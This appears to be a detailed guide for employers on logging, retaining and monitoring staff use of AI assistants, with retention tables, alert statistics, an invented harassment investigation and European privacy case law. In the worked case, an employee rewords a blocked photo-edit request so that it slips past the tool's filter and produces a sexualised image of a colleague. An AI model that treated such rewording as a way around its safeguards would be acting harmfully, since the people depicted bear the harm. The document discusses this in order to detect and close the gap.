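An international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, is close to completion. National bodies voted on the draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025), between November 2025 and February 2026. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that it had just reached the final-draft stage, and StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* lists it as a final draft. The standard sets out common requirements for logging events in AI systems and a model for organising the information. It is meant for use with a risk management system, so the firm would still have to decide which events matter based on its own risk assessment.

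A companion European standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, is further behind. It entered public enquiry in May 2026, with publication planned for May 2027. It is mainly for organisations that supply AI systems or put them into service, but VDE, a German technology association, notes that it also covers the events a deployer needs for monitoring. It is intended to become a harmonised standard under the EU AI Act, in which case organisations that follow it would be presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. Until then, a buyer can ask a supplier which fields in the draft its product records, but can't treat the answer as proof of compliance.

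### How long to keep each record

Most office assistants will fall outside the six-month log-retention rule in Article 26 of the EU AI Act, but six months is a sensible minimum for their event records too. Microsoft's default retention period would be slightly too short, since six calendar months last between 181 and 184 days.

Legal claims can arrive much later. A British worker traditionally had three months to bring a harassment claim to a tribunal. The Employment Rights Act 2025 provides for six, and tribunals can accept late claims. Under Title VII in the United States, a worker generally has 180 or 300 days to file a charge, depending on the state. In England, people usually have six years to sue for breach of contract or negligence, but normally three for personal injury.

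Keeping everything for six years would cover nearly all of these, but it would be hard to justify under data protection law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation and its UK counterpart forbid organisations to keep personal data longer than their purposes require. The EU confirmed in the Digital Omnibus that data protection law applies to personal data processed under the AI Act. A prompt archive also contains data about people who have never used the assistant, such as the subject of a grievance that an HR officer asked the assistant to summarise. Those people can ask the firm to erase their data. The firm can refuse if it needs the data for a legal claim, but that exception probably doesn't justify storing every prompt from 2,000 people in case one of them sues.

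The best compromise is to keep different records for different periods. For the firm of 2,000, these would be reasonable:

| Record | Keep for | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts and outputs | 90 days | They hold the most personal data, and most careless errors come to light within weeks |
| Event records without content | 12 months | They cover the usual time for a harassment claim, with some margin |
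| Photo edits, and emails the assistant sent, with approvals | 12 months | They can do serious harm, and victims may find out late |
| Records of a suspected incident | Until the firm rules it out or any claim ends; otherwise up to six years | They are few, and the firm has a specific reason to keep them |
| Settings, test results, risk assessments and review notes | Six years after they go out of date | They prove the firm's precautions and hold little personal data |

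If staff send 10,000 requests a day, a 90-day limit means storing about 900,000 requests at a time, instead of the 3.65 million stored with a one-year limit. Someone who broke into the archive would find about a quarter as many. These retention periods are judgements, and a bank or hospital may have sector rules that require longer ones.

Some products make this scheme awkward. Claude Enterprise applies one retention period to chats across the whole organisation, so the firm would have to set it to 90 days, copy the records it needs for longer into its own archive, and delete those copies itself when their retention periods end. Anthropic also keeps the activity feed, an event record available through the Compliance API, for six years whatever period the firm chooses. A Microsoft policy to delete prompts after one day can take up to 16 days to remove them completely.

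#### Legal holds

Once the firm reasonably expects a claim, it has to stop routinely deleting relevant records. Lawyers call this a legal hold, and both Microsoft and Google support it. If a user deletes a Gemini app conversation that is under a hold, it disappears from the user's view, but administrators can still retrieve it (Google, 2026).

Assistants keep data in several places, so a single hold may not cover all of it. For example, a hold on a Copilot user's mailbox covers prompts and responses but not Copilot Pages, which are documents that the assistant can create and which need a separate hold.

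A hold also can't restore records that have already been deleted. If someone made a sexualised image in January and the colleague heard about it in June, a 90-day limit on photo edits would have deleted the evidence in April. That is the main reason to keep photo edits for 12 months, and the added burden is small because only 40 people have the editor.

### Access, tampering and encryption

A prompt archive is an attractive target for thieves and nosy colleagues. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* argues that putting prompt text in a general audit log would seriously invade users' privacy and let anyone who took over an administrator's account harvest company secrets. Splunk sells log analysis software, but its point is sound. Many IT staff may need event records, but access to prompts and images should require a named case and a second person's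 approval, and the system should log each access.

The photo editor's log needs the tightest access restrictions. A stored copy of a sexualised image may be essential evidence, but every investigator who opens it adds to the humiliation of the colleague it depicts. Only one or two trained people should be able to see the image, and others can work from a written description.

The firm must also allow for a culprit who has access to the logs. Andrew Skelton, who leaked the Morrisons payroll, was an internal auditor. An IT administrator who misused the assistant could delete the log entry, so the firm should copy each entry to storage that the assistant's administrators can't change.

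A hash chain makes tampering with a log easier to detect. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and it changes if anyone alters the text. Software calculates each entry's hash from the entry and the previous entry's hash, so changing an old entry breaks every later link. Someone who controlled the whole chain could recalculate it, so the firm should regularly save the latest hash elsewhere. If the chain covers a hash of each prompt instead of the prompt itself, the firm can delete the prompt after 90 days without breaking the chain. A hash chain wouldn't have revealed the Copilot flaw, because it can't show that software omitted a file from an entry.

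Encryption protects the archive if someone copies the storage, provided the key is stored elsewhere. It won't stop someone whose account is allowed to decrypt the records, and a firm that loses its key can no longer read its own evidence. Encryption can also interfere with log collection. Organisations that manage their own encryption keys, for example, can't use Anthropic's export button and have to retrieve audit events through the Compliance API.

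### Whether an organisation gains by not knowing

Some employers may conclude that they would be safer keeping no logs. Under US harassment law, an employer's liability for a co-worker's conduct often depends on what it knew or should have known, and logs can prove what it knew. Logs can also make lawsuits more expensive. Office 365 for IT Pros reports a warning from the law firm Redgrave that if a log shows Copilot opened certain files for a user, even briefly, an opponent may demand those files. Employers can also cite privacy as a respectable reason to keep less.

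Under vicarious liability, an organisation can avoid liability by not keeping logs, for the same reason that it can by not monitoring. Without a log, the victim of an anonymous deepfake may be unable to show that an employee made it.

Keeping no logs protects an employer much less when the employer has to prove its own precautions. A US employer without logs would struggle to use the defence of unpreventable employee misconduct, which requires the employer to have taken steps to discover violations. In a harassment case, a British tribunal could decide that switching on a log already included in the software was a reasonable step. The FTC counted Rite Aid's missing records against the company. Even in US harassment cases, the "should have known" standard covers some things an employer chose not to find out.

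This reply also has a moral version. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that AI developers owe their long-term users duties like those of a trustee, and that whoever controls monitoring owes them care and good faith. A developer can breach these duties even if no user is harmed. This supports the idea that choosing not to look can itself be wrong, but it doesn't transfer easily to employers, because Lange bases the duties on a developer's undertaking to act for the user and says that employment is not such a relationship. The legal argument from the burden of proof is stronger.

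A carelessly drafted positive duty could still allow wilful ignorance. The EU's ban on intimate deepfakes requires providers to have safeguards that correct "observed or reported misuse". If a law applied only those words to employers, an employer that kept no logs would observe no misuse and could wait for complaints. The duty should therefore require deployers to keep the records needed to detect the misuse they can foresee.

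The duty would not require organisations to keep everything. A firm that deletes ordinary prompts after 90 days under a written schedule, for privacy reasons it recorded beforehand, is in a good position to defend the missing records. It would not be in a good position if it cut the period to 30 days one week after receiving its first complaint about the photo editor. If a firm deletes relevant records once it expects a claim, a court may infer that they were damaging.

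Keeping logs that nobody reads is also hard to defend. Anthropic tells its customers that "a record no one reviews isn't actually a control". An employer with 900,000 stored requests and no reviewer takes on the privacy risk without detecting any misuse, and a claimant can use the archive to show what the employer should have known.

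## Monitoring staff use, handling alerts and respecting privacy

Monitoring means that software or people review logs or live use to find misuse. The firm of 2,000 has 900,000 stored prompts, too many for anyone to read, so software has to select the few that a person should see. Most of what the software flags will be innocent, as with blocked requests.

### How many alerts are real

Suppose the 2,000 staff use the assistant heavily, each sending 15 prompts a day for 220 days a year. They would send 6.6 million prompts a year. If 1 in 100,000 is misuse, there are 66 cases a year. A detector that catches 90% of misuse and wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent prompts will produce about 59 true alerts and 6,600 false ones, so fewer than one alert in 100 will be real.

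The firm can add a second check, such as a slower model that also reads the rest of the conversation. If the second check keeps 90% of the true alerts and 2% of the false ones, about 53 true and 132 false alerts remain, so 29% are true. Together, the two checks miss about 13 of the 66 cases.

Without the second check, about 30 alerts would reach a person every working day. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take about 555 hours a year, or about a third of one employee's time. The firm could spare that time, but the reviewer would read more than three innocent prompts per employee each year. If the errors were equally likely to fall on any employee, about 96% of staff would have at least one innocent prompt read.

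With the second check, a person needs to review fewer than one alert a day. If each review takes half an hour and each real case takes another ten hours, the total is about 620 hours a year. One experienced investigator could do this part-time, with a trained deputy to cover absences and handle any alert about the investigator.

A single alert justifies a closer look but not a punishment. If the firm suspended everyone whose prompt passed both checks, it would suspend more than two innocent people for every guilty one. The odds also depend heavily on how common the misuse is:

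| How common misuse is | Cases a year | True alerts after both checks | False alerts after both checks | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 prompts | 660 | 535 | 132 | 80% |
| 1 in 100,000 prompts | 66 | 53 | 132 | 29% |
| 1 in 1 million prompts | 7 | 5 | 132 | 4% |

Careless handling of client data might be as common as the rate in the first row, while sexualised images of colleagues are probably rarer than the rate in the last. If the detector is equally accurate for both, an alert about sexualised images, the more serious accusation, is less likely to be correct than one about client data.

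Restricting a tool reduces false alerts as well as misuse. If only 40 marketing staff can use the photo editor and each makes 15 edits a day, they make 132,000 edits a year. The same two checks would wrongly flag fewer than three of those edits.

These error rates are assumptions, and real ones may be worse. The best filter in the COGNIT-Guard tests wrongly blocked 0.42% of harmless items, a rate that would give this firm about 550 false alerts a year after both checks. The second check may also repeat the first one's mistakes. If both flag harmless prompts for alarming words, the second might keep 20% of the false alerts instead of 2%, and only 4% of the remaining alerts would be real. The firm can measure both kinds of error by planting test prompts and counting how many alerts the investigator rejects.

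### One alert from detection to outcome

In this invented case, someone using a marketing designer's account asks the photo-editing tool one morning to remove a woman's jacket and shirt from a picture. The tool's filter blocks the request. The second check finds that the picture shows a face, although the library should contain only product pictures, and that the same account added the file earlier that morning. The check then alerts the investigator.

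The investigator reads the request and the event record before opening the picture, because there could be an innocent explanation, such as a clothing brochure. The picture is a colleague's portrait from the intranet. The log also shows that a reworded request succeeded at 10:51 and that the account emailed the result to two co-workers, so the case no longer depends on a filter's score.

The investigator puts a hold on the relevant prompts, images, emails and login records, and notes when and why she opened each one. An administrator suspends the designer's access to the editor, which doesn't settle whether the designer did it. Because rewording got past the filter, the administrator also turns the editor off for the other 39 users until the firm closes the gap.

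The colleague in the portrait should hear about the image from someone she trusts, that day if possible, and should not have to look at it. The firm asks what would help her, such as time off or not having to work with the designer. If the two must be separated, the designer should move unless she prefers to. She also needs to know how to contact the police and how long she has to bring a tribunal claim. The firm tells the two recipients not to forward the image and, once it has secured one copy, has them delete theirs.

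She may not want to make a formal complaint. The firm should take that seriously, but it can't promise to do nothing, because it now knows about the image and has a duty to other staff as well.

The designer then gets the allegation and the evidence in writing, time to prepare, and a hearing before a manager who did not investigate the case. In Britain he can bring a colleague or a union representative. *Employment practices and data protection* (2023), guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, says employers should let workers see monitoring results and explain or challenge them. It warns that records can be misleading, for instance if a computer resets to the wrong time zone.

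He says that he left his computer unlocked and somebody else made the image, which the firm can check. The second login step was approved on his phone at 10:39, so he was probably at his desk shortly before the request, but this doesn't prove who typed it. In separate interviews, both recipients say he told them about the picture at lunch. Together, the login record and the interviews are enough for the manager to conclude that he made and shared the image, and dismissal would be a reasonable penalty.

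If the recipients had known nothing and several people sat nearby, the manager might have had to find the allegation unproved. The firm should then restore the accused employee's access and keep no note on his file calling him a suspect. It should still support the colleague, since someone did make the image.

Finally, the firm requires a second person to approve every file that enters the picture library and uses software to reject files that contain faces. It sends the successful wording to the supplier and adds it to its own tests. It also corrects its risk assessment, which had assumed that marketing staff could open only product pictures.

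### Four ways of looking

| Method | What it finds best | What it tends to miss | What people have to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous screening | Misuse that is visible in the request or the output | Misuse that depends on outside facts | Flagged prompts |
| Random sampling | Common careless errors | Rare, deliberate misuse | Every prompt in the sample |
| Review after a complaint | Serious misuse that someone has noticed | Misuse that nobody notices or dares to report | Prompts connected with the complaint |
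| Aggregate statistics | Trends, such as a rise in blocked requests | Individual cases | No prompts |

Random sampling is nearly useless against rare misuse. If a reviewer read 1,000 random prompts a month, the firm could expect to find one of the 66 yearly cases about once every eight years. Sampling works much better for careless errors. If a manager checks 200 AI summaries that staff sent to clients and finds an invented claim in ten of them, the true rate is probably between 3% and 9%. That estimate is precise enough to show that staff aren't checking the summaries, and the manager needs to read only the finished work, not the prompts behind it.

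Aggregate statistics intrude least. The ICO suggests reports that show trends without identifying individual workers. But a count can still identify people in a small group. If only three employees can add files to the picture library, a report of two rejected faces narrows the source to those three. The firm could combine any group of fewer than ten with a larger one.

The best method therefore depends on the misuse. Continuous screening suits image requests and confidential attachments, where the harm is serious and software can detect it. Sampling suits client summaries. Counting the records opened works best for a departing salesperson who collects client records.

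### Complaints about misuse that the firm can't see

A detector on the firm's assistant won't find an image that an employee makes with a free app on his own phone. If staff committed another 66 acts of misuse on private devices, the 53 acts it catches would be 40% of all misuse instead of 81%.

The firm would usually learn about such an image from the person it shows or from someone who received it. Anyone reporting it needs more than one place to do so, in case the culprit runs one of them.

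The firm should not ask people to forward a sexualised image as proof, because that spreads it further. A description is enough to start, and a trained person can collect the evidence later. Complaints about images need a reply within a day. The firm should also accept anonymous reports, preferably through a system that lets the investigator ask questions without learning who the reporter is.

Dobbin and Kalev's research suggests that grievance procedures often provoke retaliation. A written promise that nobody will suffer for complaining does little by itself, so the firm could also check a few months later whether the person who complained has received worse shifts, a poor appraisal or fewer assignments.

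An investigation into misuse on private devices relies mostly on witnesses. The firm generally can't search an employee's own phone, and the ICO says employers should not capture workers' private use of their devices. But the firm can interview the recipients, keep messages they choose to hand over, and search its own chat system for copies. A complaint is usually better evidence than a filter's alert because a person has seen something. People can still be mistaken or malicious, so the accused needs the same fair hearing.

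### The limits set by privacy law

#### The Bărbulescu judgment

The leading European case concerns Bogdan Bărbulescu, an engineer in charge of sales who used Yahoo Messenger to answer clients at his employer's request. The European Court of Human Rights' *Monitoring of an employee’s electronic communications amounted to a breach* (2017) recounts that the company banned personal use of its equipment. In July 2007 the company recorded his messages for eight days, then confronted him with a 45-page transcript of messages to his brother and his fiancée, some of them intimate. It dismissed him, and the Romanian courts upheld the decision.

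The court held by eleven votes to six that Romania had failed to protect his right to private life and correspondence. He had known about the ban, but an employer's rules cannot "reduce private social life in the workplace to zero". The court did not forbid monitoring. European Court of Human Rights' *Grand Chamber judgment in the case of Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017) lists what national authorities should examine:

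- whether the employer gave clear notice before monitoring began;
- how far the monitoring went, including whether it covered content or only traffic, how long it lasted and how many people saw the results;
- whether the employer had legitimate reasons, which must be weightier for reading content;
- whether a less intrusive method would have worked;
- what happened to the employee, and whether the employer used the results for its stated aim;
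- what safeguards the employee had.

The judgment is addressed to governments and courts, not private companies, but an employer whose case reaches a European court should expect similar questions. A line in an AI policy saying that "use may be monitored" would be a weak answer to the first question. The notice should explain that software screens every prompt, which kinds of misuse it looks for, and when a person may read what an employee wrote.

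Timing also matters during an investigation. The Romanian courts never established when the company had read Bărbulescu's messages. In its full judgment, the European Court of Human Rights treated access to content at any stage of disciplinary proceedings as contrary to transparency. This is a good reason for the firm's investigator to note when she opens each record, and for the firm to tell the designer what it has read before asking him to explain himself.

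Bărbulescu's messages went to other people, but a prompt goes to a machine, so a court might not treat it as correspondence. An employee's prompt about a diagnosis or a divorce would probably still fall under private life.

#### UK guidance on monitoring workers

The ICO requires employers to carry out a written data protection impact assessment before they monitor emails and messages, and prompts raise the same risks. An employer must have a defined purpose and should not monitor "just in case". It should look at traffic data before content, and use it to narrow down whose content it needs. In one ICO example, a recruitment agency suspects that workers are passing secrets to a competitor. It uses itemised call records to narrow down the suspects before monitoring anyone more closely. The firm could do the same with its counts of client records.

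Information about health, trade union membership and sexual orientation gets extra legal protection. The ICO points out that a bank that monitors all its email will probably capture messages to union representatives or occupational health staff, so the bank should identify an additional legal condition for handling them. Prompts may be even more revealing, because people ask an assistant to draft such messages.

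If managers knowingly let staff use the assistant for personal tasks, such as planning holidays, the employer also can't cite its ban on personal use to justify reading those conversations.

Secret monitoring is acceptable only in exceptional cases, such as suspected crime or gross misconduct, where telling the worker would ruin the investigation. Senior managers should authorise it, for as short a time as possible. These conditions might allow a firm to secretly monitor a salesperson whom it has good reason to suspect of copying the client list, but they would not allow a secret filter on all 2,000 accounts.

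The ICO also expects human involvement in decisions to be meaningful. In its example, a courier company's HR manager checks tracking data and talks to the worker before issuing a warning, so the decision isn't solely automated. A manager who approved every suspension the software recommended would not meet that standard. The guidance on this point predates the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which relaxed the rules on automated decisions but kept a right to human intervention. The Act's data protection provisions are now in force, according to the current web page for the ICO's *Employment practices and data protection*.

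#### German works councils

In Germany, many employers need the agreement of the works council, a body elected by the staff, before they can monitor how staff use an AI tool. The rule, as quoted by the German parliament's research service (Bundestag, 2021), covers technical devices "designed" to monitor workers' behaviour or performance. The law firm Loschelder (2024) explains that a device meets this description if it is objectively suited to collecting such information, whatever the employer intends.

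In the Bundesarbeitsgericht's *Beschluss vom 16. Juli 2024* (2024), Germany's highest labour court ruled that a works council had a right to decide jointly with the employer on a headset system that let managers listen to conversations between staff, even though nobody recorded them. A filter that scans prompts and keeps no log would probably need the works council's agreement too.

If an employer starts using a system without the works council's agreement, the council can ask a court to stop it, and a conciliation committee can set the conditions for its use, according to Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026). The governing coalition wants to speed up the introduction of AI at work while respecting these rights, but as of July 2026 employers and unions had not yet worked out proposals.

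SHRM, an association of HR professionals, reports on a Hamburg case in which staff used ChatGPT through private accounts. The court found that the works council had no right of joint decision over monitoring, because the employer could not monitor those accounts. Under the rule, an employer that supplies named, logged accounts therefore has to negotiate with the works council. An employer that lets staff use their own accounts may not have to, but it can't see most of the misuse.

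Monitoring can be unlawful even when staff have been told about it or have agreed to it. *Keine Kündigung infolge illegaler Überwachung des PC!* (TLfDI, 2017), a press release from a German data protection authority, describes a 2017 case in which an employer told its staff that it was recording every keystroke and taking regular screenshots. The employer then dismissed an employee for private use of his work computer. The dismissal failed for two reasons, according to the court's statement, reprinted by the legal publisher NWB (2017). The recording was disproportionate because the employer had no fact-based suspicion of a crime or other serious breach, and the private use that the employee admitted did not justify dismissal without an earlier warning.

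In *Technische Überwachungseinrichtung* (2017), the Bundesarbeitsgericht also considered an agreement that allowed an employer to record and analyse employees' individual work steps throughout their working time. The court treated this as a serious intrusion into their personal rights.

#### New South Wales

The bill published by NSW Parliament addresses excessive surveillance only in systems that allocate work, so that part probably doesn't cover a misuse filter. The general safety duty might cover one, because heavy monitoring could make people ill.

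### How monitoring affects staff

The best summary of the evidence comes from Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance*, a meta-analysis that combined 70 independent samples. It measured the relationship between electronic monitoring and each outcome as a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1:

| Outcome | Correlation with monitoring |
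|---|---|
| Stress | 0.11 |
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 |
| Performance | −0.01 |
| Counterproductive behaviour | 0.09 |

These effects are small. If a firm monitored half its staff, a correlation of 0.11 would mean that about 54% of monitored employees were more stressed than the firm's typical employee, compared with 46% of the rest. But Siegel and colleagues think that laboratory studies, some of which lasted only minutes, probably underestimate the effects on stress, satisfaction and performance in real workplaces.

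The last result is the most relevant to misuse. Counterproductive behaviour means voluntarily breaking an organisation's norms, for example by wasting its resources or humiliating a co-worker. On average, monitored employees behaved slightly worse, although monitoring is supposed to reduce such behaviour and some individual studies found that it did. One explanation, from Siegel and colleagues, is that people who see monitoring as a sign of distrust may retaliate against the organisation.

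The correlation doesn't prove this, because employers may monitor more closely where staff already break rules. Most of the research concerns monitoring of productivity, and the field studies come largely from call centres. Staff might welcome a filter that silently checks for sexualised images, which is very different from software that times every phone call. Even so, the results are a reason to doubt that monitoring automatically deters misuse, and an employer shouldn't count on it to halve the chance of an incident, as assumed in the earlier worked example.

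The meta-analysis also suggests that performance targets and feedback may worsen the effects on stress and satisfaction. The firm should therefore keep its misuse alerts out of appraisals and never use prompt counts to judge how hard people work. For legal reasons, the ICO also warns employers against gradually using monitoring data for new purposes.

### Whether a duty to prevent misuse justifies reading everyone's prompts

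An employer has a serious argument for reading everything staff enter into AI tools and everything the tools produce. Anti-harassment law may require it to prove that it took all reasonable steps to prevent harassment. It can't identify an abusive message from traffic data, and victims can't complain about images they don't know exist.

A positive duty would strengthen an employer's argument that the risk of liability justifies monitoring staff. In Bărbulescu v Romania, one of the Romanian courts had mentioned the risk of a company being liable for illegal activity online. The European Court of Human Rights called this risk "theoretical" because nothing suggested that Bărbulescu had exposed his employer to it. An employer under a positive duty could reply that its own risk is real, since it can breach the duty before anyone does anything wrong.

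The duty might also change the legal basis for monitoring in the UK. Employers often rely on their "legitimate interests", which they must balance against workers' interests, and a worker can object. If monitoring is necessary to comply with a legal obligation, neither the balancing test nor the right to object applies. But the employer must identify the law or official guidance that clearly sets out the obligation. In the ICO's example, a finance company has to record calls under its regulator's rules, and it records only what those rules require. A duty to take "all reasonable steps" would be a poor basis for reading every prompt, because it doesn't explicitly require employers to read any.

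Having people read all 6.6 million prompts, at ten seconds each, would also take more than 18,000 hours a year, or about 11 full-time readers. Even if they never made a mistake, they would find only 13 more cases than the two automated checks, or one for every 500,000 prompts they read. They would also see every question about an illness and every draft letter to a union, whereas with the automated checks the investigator opens about 185 alerts a year.

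Automated screening of all prompts is much easier to defend, provided that staff know about it, it looks only for listed kinds of serious misuse, and it keeps no scores on innocent prompts. It still monitors staff who aren't suspected of anything, as the German keylogger did, but the keylogger stored everything for the employer to examine, while a filter can let innocent prompts pass without showing them to anyone. A German court might not accept that distinction. A specific complaint or confirmed alert makes it much easier to justify reading one account's prompts for the relevant days.

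A tribunal is unlikely to call a step reasonable if privacy law forbids it, so an employer shouldn't lose its defence for refusing to read everyone's prompts. But privacy law doesn't excuse an employer that does nothing, because many precautions involve no monitoring. The ICO suggests blocking certain websites instead of watching who visits them. Taking the photo editor away from 1,960 people likewise protects their colleagues without requiring the firm to look at anything those people do.
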